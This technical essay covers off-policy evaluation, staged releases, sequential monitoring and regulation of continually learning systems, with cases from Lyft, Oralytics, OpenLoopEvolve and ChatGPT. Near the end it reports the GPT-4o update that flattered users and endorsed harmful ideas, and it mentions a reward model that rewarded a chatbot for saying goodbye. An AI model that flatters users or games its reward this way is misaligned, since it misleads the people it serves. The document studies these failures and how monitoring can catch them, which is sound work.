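| | Hard requests | Easy requests | Share of its requests that are hard | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 50% | 90% | 80% | 58% |
| Small model | 40% | 80% | 20% | 72% |

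The large model looks worse because programmers save it for hard requests. An analyst can correct for this if the log records difficulty, but otherwise weighting by the logged choices can't remove the bias. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) studies language-model evaluation when the choice of model is confounded in this way. It concludes that choosing among families of models for deployment would still require a live randomized trial.

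### Old logs and repeated selection

Importance weights correct for changes in the policy but not for changes in users or equipment, so using a longer log can make an estimate more precise but less accurate. Suppose the code editor logs 2,500 suggestions a week in some state, and the acceptance rate is near 40% but falling by half a percentage point a week. An average over the last week has a standard error of about 1 point and overstates the current rate by about a quarter of a point. Averaging over the last sixteen weeks reduces the standard error to about a quarter of a point, but the result overstates the current rate by about 4 points.

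Testing many policies on one log and picking the highest estimate also tends to overstate the winner's value. Suppose 100 candidates are equally good and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.01. The highest estimate will be about 0.025 too high on average, so the operator will probably see an improvement where none exists. Evaluating the winner on new data removes this bias. High-confidence policy improvement does the same by holding out test data, but only if the operator doesn't return to that data after each failure. If 20 policies each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing the test, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

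When a policy learns in a live system, the log used to evaluate it may also have trained it, which is easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues' concern about overfitting to lucky actions then applies to the evaluation too, because a policy that copies the luckiest decisions in a log will score well on that same log.

### Effects that appear only after deployment

A fixed log also can't show how users would react to a policy that changes their habits. In the earlier example of programmers who tire of suggestions, the best policy shows suggestions at a third of moments and has an average reward of 0.033 per moment. Suppose an operator uses that policy's log to evaluate a policy that always shows them. Importance sampling gives each logged suggestion a weight of 3 and estimates an average reward of 0.10, three times the current level. After deployment, tired programmers accept far fewer suggestions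 and the average reward is −0.10.

The weights, probabilities and logged rewards in this example are all correct. The error comes from assuming that the acceptance rate doesn't depend on the policy. Recording recent suggestions in the state and using a sequential estimator wouldn't help much. If the current policy chooses independently at each moment, it shows suggestions at 20 moments in a row only about three times in ten billion, so the log would contain almost no evidence about the fatigue that such long runs cause. A live experiment could reveal this fatigue if it lasted long enough for programmers to tire.

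### Language-model policies

The horizon problem is extreme for language models because they generate hundreds or thousands of tokens per answer. If a new model gives each token in a 500-token answer 1.01 times the probability the old model gave it, the answer's weight is $1.01^{500} \approx 145$. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training methods, notes that the variance of such weights grows exponentially with length.

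*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that training should weight whole answers instead of individual tokens, because the reward applies to the whole answer. One way to keep these weights manageable is to take the geometric mean per token, which gives 1.01 in the example. But a 50-token answer with the same 1% differences would also get 1.01, although its true weight is 1.64. *VESPO* criticizes this kind of normalization for introducing a length-dependent bias. The bias may be acceptable in training, where the weights only scale an update, but it undermines an evaluation meant to estimate the new model's true value.

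Importance sampling can be inaccurate even when the exact probabilities are known. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) simulated sequences of 25 to 400 tokens with exact weights. For medium and large changes in policy, a measure of the log's coverage of the new policy's typical outputs fell from above 0.8 to below 0.01 as the sequences got longer, and the error of importance sampling grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5. For small changes, coverage stayed above 0.70, so logged answers may still help to compare closely related checkpoints.

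In the same simulation, a direct method, which scores new outputs instead of reweighting old ones, had an error of about 0.01 at every length. Operators can use this method because they can run a new language model on old prompts without showing the answers to anyone. The answers are still hard to score because no user has reacted to them. A reward model can predict the reactions, but its predictions can be wrong for a new chatbot. Meta's reward model ranked earlier chatbots accurately but also rewarded the new one for saying goodbye.

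Other methods compare new outputs with old ones that already have scores. *OTROPE* (2026) matches the new model's unlabelled answers to labelled answers from older models using *optimal transport*, which pairs items from two collections so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. It needs no likelihoods, so long answers don't produce extreme weights. Its accuracy depends on similar answers deserving similar scores, an assumption that can fail for code, where two answers can differ by one character and only one of them may run.

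Agents are also harder to evaluate offline because each action changes what they see next. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model of the environment on logged sessions and runs the new agent inside it. This avoids importance weights, but the model has to predict the results of actions the old agents may never have taken, and its mistakes can build up over a session.

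Operators can also limit the evaluation to a decision with only a few options, which keeps importance weights moderate and makes the log more likely to contain every option. The health-coaching study compared policies for choosing a tool and a style of reply, not the wording of each message. Operators can use such an evaluation to learn whether the coach should use a particular tool more often, but not whether a new checkpoint has started to give worse advice in the same style.

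## Release checks, live experiments and monitoring

Operators can use offline evaluation to reject some bad checkpoints, but it can't show how users will react to behaviour that no earlier policy produced. Operators therefore often release a checkpoint in stages, each reaching more users than the last. The stages take time, so a service that updates its policy every few hours has to shorten or skip some of them.

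### Stages of a release

Suppose the code editor handles a million decisions an hour, shows a suggestion each time, and has an acceptance rate of 40%. A new checkpoint could go through six stages:

| Stage | What the operator does | What it can reveal | Users exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Runs fixed cases with known answers | Lost abilities, broken output | None |
| Shadow run | Copies live requests to the checkpoint and discards its output | Crashes, slow responses, odd mixes of actions | None |
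| Small share of traffic | Serves 1% of users | Severe harm | 1% |
| Comparison experiment | Assigns users at random to the old or new version | Moderate differences | Up to half |
| Monitoring | Tracks results after full release | Rare or slow problems | All |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier version | | All, until it finishes |

Test suites are less precise than they look. For example, the old and new checkpoints might get different results on 50 of a suite's 1,000 cases. Even if the checkpoints are equally good, their scores will typically differ by chance by $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$ cases, or 0.7 percentage points. A gate that blocks only significant regressions, like the one for Cursor's Composer, could easily miss a loss of one point.

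A shadow run uses real requests, but nobody reacts to the output. It is also a weak test of a sequential policy, because the current policy creates the situations in which the new one is tested. In a load balancer, for example, the new checkpoint would be tested on queues that the current policy produced, not the ones its own mistakes would cause.

Half an hour at 1% of traffic gives 5,000 decisions, so the measured acceptance rate has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. That is precise enough to clearly show a fall in acceptance from 40% to 35%, but not a fall to 39.5%.

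A comparison experiment can detect smaller differences if it has enough data. At the usual 5% significance level, detecting a 1% relative loss (from 40% to 39.6%) with 80% probability takes about 470,000 decisions, or half an hour of the service's entire traffic. Detecting a loss one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as much data, or 47 hours of traffic. These figures treat decisions as independent, but a programmer who dislikes one suggestion may well dislike the next, so a real experiment would need more data.

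Rollback involves more than reloading the old actor. If the operator keeps the latest critic, its estimates still describe the withdrawn policy. The next training batch may also include data from the faulty version, and if the reward caused the fault, further training will probably reproduce it. Rollback does not turn suggestions back on for programmers who disabled them.

### Small losses that pass every gate

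Suppose each update makes the service 0.1% worse, perhaps because the reward slightly favours the wrong behaviour. With an update every five hours, each comparison can use at most five million decisions. Even with all of them, the experiment would reliably detect only losses of about 0.3% or more. After $n$ updates, performance is $0.999^n$ of its original level:

| Updates | Time | Loss against the previous version | Loss against the original |
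|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 2 days | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 10 days | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 21 days | 0.1% | 9.5% |

A service can therefore lose almost a tenth of its performance in three weeks even though every release passes its check. The example pessimistically assumes that every update is harmful. Random gains and losses of 0.1% would mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of only about 1% after 100 updates.

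An operator can detect loss that accumulates across updates by comparing each candidate with a fixed older checkpoint as well as with its predecessor. The old checkpoint has to run at the same time as the candidate, because its past results reflect past users. If 1% of users stay on the old checkpoint, they supply 50,000 decisions per cycle, which gives a standard error of about 0.22 points. After 20 updates, the accumulated loss is about 0.8 points, more than three times the standard error.

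A fixed reference becomes less useful as conditions change. If programmers' preferences change, an old checkpoint performs worse for reasons unrelated to the updates, and a mediocre candidate can beat it. The operator then needs a newer reference, but replacing it after every release would bring back the original problem. Users who stay on the old version may also get worse service.

It also matters whether the gate blocks only significant regressions or passes only significant improvements. Suppose the standard error of a comparison is 0.5% of performance and both kinds of gate use a one-sided 5% test. The first would pass a candidate that is 0.1% worse about 93% of the time, and the second only about 3% of the time. But the second would also reject about 93% of candidates that are 0.1% better, so a learner that improves in small steps would rarely release an update.

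### Checking results as they arrive

Operators want to stop a bad release early, so they check the results repeatedly, but ordinary significance tests assume a single check at a sample size chosen in advance. If a team runs a 5% test at ten equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%, rising to about 37% with a hundred checks.

*Sequential* tests allow for repeated looks. A simple one keeps a running number that starts at 1 and compares two explanations of the data: an acceptance rate of 40% and a rate of 36%. Each acceptance multiplies the number by $0.36/0.40 = 0.9$, and each rejection multiplies it by $0.64/0.60 \approx 1.067$. If the rate is still 40%, the average multiplier is

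$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 1.067 = 1,$$

so the number has no tendency to grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 to one in 20. The operator can check after every suggestion and roll back when the number reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the rate has really fallen to 36%, the number reaches 20 after about 900 suggestions on average.

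That 5% applies to each release, so with an update every five hours, up to 88 releases a year could trigger a needless rollback. Raising the threshold to 1,000 cuts that number to fewer than two, but the test then needs about 2,000 suggestions to detect the fall.

The test assumes that 40% is the right rate for a healthy service. If programmers accept fewer suggestions at weekends, the test will raise false alarms then. A sequential comparison with users on the reference checkpoint avoids this, but it needs more data because both rates must be estimated.

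### A champion, a challenger and a canary

*OpenLoopEvolve* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a release gate, monitoring and rollback in one algorithm. The system changes a language-model agent's *loop policy* rather than the model's weights. The loop policy is the set of written rules for how the agent plans, uses tools, checks its work, recovers from errors and stops.

The current version is the *Champion*. When enough feedback has arrived, a language model proposes a modified version, the *Challenger*. The system runs both on the same tasks under the same conditions and computes the relative change in score for each task:

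$$r_i = \frac{q_i(\text{Challenger}) - q_i(\text{Champion})}{\max\big(|q_i(\text{Champion})|,\ \epsilon\big)}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by a number near zero. Pairing removes much of the noise caused by differences in task difficulty.

The Challenger must then meet four separate conditions, on benefit, quality of evidence, worst-case risk and cost. For example, if it gains 10% on nine tasks and loses 50% on the tenth, its average gain is 4%, so it could pass the benefit condition and still fail on worst-case risk.

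A Challenger that passes takes over only when the next task begins, so each outcome belongs to exactly one version. This avoids the problem of sessions that span a deployment. A *canary monitor* then tracks the new version's results. If they get worse, the system restores the parent version and excludes the results that triggered the rollback from the next round of proposals.

This online mode compares each Challenger only with the current Champion, so small losses can accumulate. After 100 losses of 0.1%, rolling back to the parent would undo only one of them and leave the service 9.4% below its original level. The system's offline mode, which searches stored records before deployment, compares every candidate in a search with the same Champion.

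Wang and colleagues tested both modes on a benchmark in which an agent runs a simulated business for a year. Each setting had three runs:

| Setting | Average final funds | Runs that survived the year |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own agent | $518,000 | 1 of 3 |
| Fixed initial loop policy | $366,000 | 1 of 3 |
| Online updates | $879,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Policy found offline, then frozen | $975,000 | 3 of 3 |

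The frozen policy did best, which gives some support for testing before deployment, but with only three runs, a single bankruptcy can change the ranking. No setting released Challengers without a gate, so the experiment doesn't show how much the gate contributed. In the online mode, the paired evaluations used 86% as many tokens as the business tasks. Paired runs also need tasks that the system can repeat, which rules out most live feedback.

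### Lyft's switchback experiment

Some services can't use an ordinary A/B test, because what happens to one group affects the other. Lyft had this problem when it tested its learned matching system, because the same drivers served riders from both groups. If the new algorithm spreads drivers more evenly across a city, riders matched by the old algorithm benefit too.

Suppose Lyft can't find a driver for 10% of requests, and the new algorithm would reduce this to 8.7% if it made every match. In an A/B test it makes half the matches, so the overall rate might fall to about 9.35%. But both groups share the same drivers, so the rate could fall equally in both, and the test would show no effect. The test can also overstate the benefit if the new algorithm takes the best-placed drivers from the control group, making it look useful even when the city as a whole gains nothing.

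In a *switchback* experiment, the whole market uses one algorithm for a period and then the other. Azagirre and colleagues illustrate the design with one-hour periods. A random draw assigns the first hour to the old or new algorithm, and the second hour gets the other one. A new draw assigns each following pair of hours in the same way through the week. The next week reverses every assignment, so each hour of the week appears once under each algorithm. Each region has its own draws, and the analysts discard data from just before and just after each switch.

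One-hour periods were too short. The algorithm can send drivers to a busy area only by giving them trips that end there, so most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch. Lyft therefore needed periods of more than four hours. A week contains 168 one-hour periods but only 28 six-hour ones, and discarding the first three hours of each six-hour period would also waste half the data, so each new version of the algorithm took much longer to test.

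The experiment covered all of Lyft's regions and gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Requests with no driver found | −13% |
| Cancellations by riders | −3% |
| Rides with a five-star rating | +1% |
| Annual revenue, by Lyft's internal estimate | More than $30 million extra |

Azagirre and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at Lyft, give no margins of error for these figures. Lyft measured the first three changes during the experiment, while the revenue figure also depends on the company's model of a whole year.

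The experiment tested a learning procedure rather than a particular policy, and only under the conditions of one month in 2021. If matching rounds are four seconds apart and the new algorithm ran for half of a 30-day month, the test covered about 324,000 rounds, compared with 7.9 million in a year. The result is good evidence that the procedure worked at the time, but it can't rule out a fault that takes six months to develop or one that appears when another team changes its pricing software.

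Azagirre and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to trust an algorithm that can change itself. An operator can gather new evidence by repeating the experiment, perhaps for two weeks each quarter, but would have to decide whether the critic keeps learning during the control periods. If it does, some of its data come from the old algorithm's matches; otherwise, its values are several hours out of date each time the new algorithm resumes.

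### The Oralytics trial

The fullest public record of monitoring for a live learner comes from Oralytics, a much smaller system. It is a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Participants get an electric toothbrush with sensors, and twice a day the learner decides whether to send a prompt about an hour before they usually brush.

The learner is a bandit with no critic. It estimates how much a prompt would improve the reward in each situation and how uncertain that estimate is. Under *Thompson sampling*, the probability of sending a prompt is the probability that the improvement is positive. For example, if the estimated improvement is 2 with a standard deviation of 4, that probability is 69%. Oralytics used a smoother version of this rule and updated its estimates every Sunday with data from all participants. The reward was brushing quality minus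 a penalty for prompting people who had recently received many prompts, which partly accounts for fatigue.

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani et al., 2024) describes a trial planned for 70 participants. The trial eventually enrolled 79 people for 70 days each, between September 2023 and July 2024. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang et al., 2024) analyses data from only 72 of them, because an engineering fault had saved the other seven people's data incorrectly.

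The researchers had to register the trial's design in advance, so they wanted to avoid improvised repairs. They specified three fallback methods beforehand:

- Each morning, the system prepared a schedule of prompts for the rest of the participant's 70 days. If the phone couldn't get a new schedule, it used the last one.
- If the system couldn't build a schedule, it sent each prompt with probability 0.5.
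- If data were missing or malformed, the system stored them but left them out of the update.

They also kept every prompt's probability away from 0 and 1. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) describes simulations before the trial that used limits of 0.1 and 0.9 to help later analysis. *reBandit* (2024) reports limits of 0.2 and 0.8 for MiWaves, a related trial on cannabis use. With a floor of 0.1, even someone for whom prompts seem useless gets about 14 of them over 140 decisions. In return, no one-step importance weight in a later evaluation can exceed 10.

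The monitoring system sorted faults by severity. Red faults harm participants or ruin the data, yellow ones stop the learner from working properly, and green ones only need documenting. Staff also checked each day whether anyone was getting too many or too few prompts. The trial's faults included:

| Fault | Participants affected | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Learning service down for two days, in November and again in January | 23, then 24 | Phones used the last schedule |
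| Failure to read the database, three times | 1, 1 and 5 | Prompts sent with probability 0.5 |
| App data unavailable, on eight days | 1 each day | System left the data out of the update |
| Blank schedules sent to phones | Some | Engineers fixed the fault the next business day |

The blank schedules are the most instructive fault because the learner was working correctly. Another program sent out empty schedules because it didn't wait long enough to collect everyone's. Staff found the problem when they saw on a dashboard that very few people had prompts scheduled. MiWaves had a similar fault. Staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the learner's records didn't change, and one person then received the decision meant for another (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026, *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*).

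Neither trial detected an unreasonable number of prompts or a probability outside its limits. But the 2026 paper defines compromised learning as technical failure, such as malformed data, and excludes causes such as a change in the population. A policy that got steadily worse on well-formed data might therefore not trigger an alarm. Every Oralytics participant also used the learning algorithm, so the trial had no comparison group on a fixed rule.

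After the trial, the researchers checked whether the learner had really learned anything. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times with no benefit from prompts in that situation, then compared the learner's estimates with those from the real trial. The evidence of benefit held up for evening decisions about people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before. In a similar morning situation, with more prompts in the past week, the estimated benefit had risen during the trial, but the simulations produced the same pattern by chance. An operator who watched only the rising estimate would have concluded that the learner was improving.

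### The GPT-4o rollback

A release can pass its checks and still be harmful if the checks measure the wrong thing. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and endorsed harmful ideas. Four days later, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It had already returned users to an earlier version.

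This was a discrete release, not live learning. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates in the roughly one year since its launch. OpenAI had far more time to examine each one than a service that updates every five hours.

In a second post, on 2 May, OpenAI explained why its review had missed the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed, since such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

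The A/B test needed a measure that didn't depend on immediate approval, such as a direct evaluation of sycophancy or users' satisfaction months later. Without one, a larger test might only have measured more precisely how much users enjoy flattery. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but nobody can measure long-term satisfaction within a five-hour release cycle.

OpenAI was able to roll back fairly quickly because it had a single faulty release and a known earlier version. With an update every five hours, 19 more would have gone out in those four days, and the operator would have had to identify the last good version.

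### Rules for systems that keep learning

Regulators face the same difficulty as Lyft, because they normally approve a product, and each update turns a learner into a different one. The European Union's AI Act (2024) addresses this for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring and some medical devices. A code editor's suggestions would not normally count as high-risk.

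Under Article 15(4) of the Act, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. For example, a hiring system that rarely selects people from one group gets little evidence about how well they would have performed. The article doesn't prescribe a method for correcting this.

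Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any *substantial modification*. A change that results from continued learning doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The article doesn't specify how precise the description must be. A provider can't list future weights, so it would presumably have to describe the updating procedure and the range of performance it allows.

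These duties were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

In 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* for a medical device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without a new application for each one, as long as it follows the plan. In its guidance of December 2024, the FDA asks for three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data, retraining, performance tests and the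 release of updates. The FDA allows for automatic updates but recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify.

Such a plan suits periodic updates with a release gate much better than updating in place, because the maker has to test a change before patients receive it. For a learner like the one in Oralytics, a plan could allow new estimates every week, keep each prompt's probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and require the old version to stay in use whenever a test fails. The version used for comparison would matter as much as the test, because if each version only had to be no more than 0.1% worse than the one before, two years of weekly updates could lower performance by almost 10% without violating the plan.
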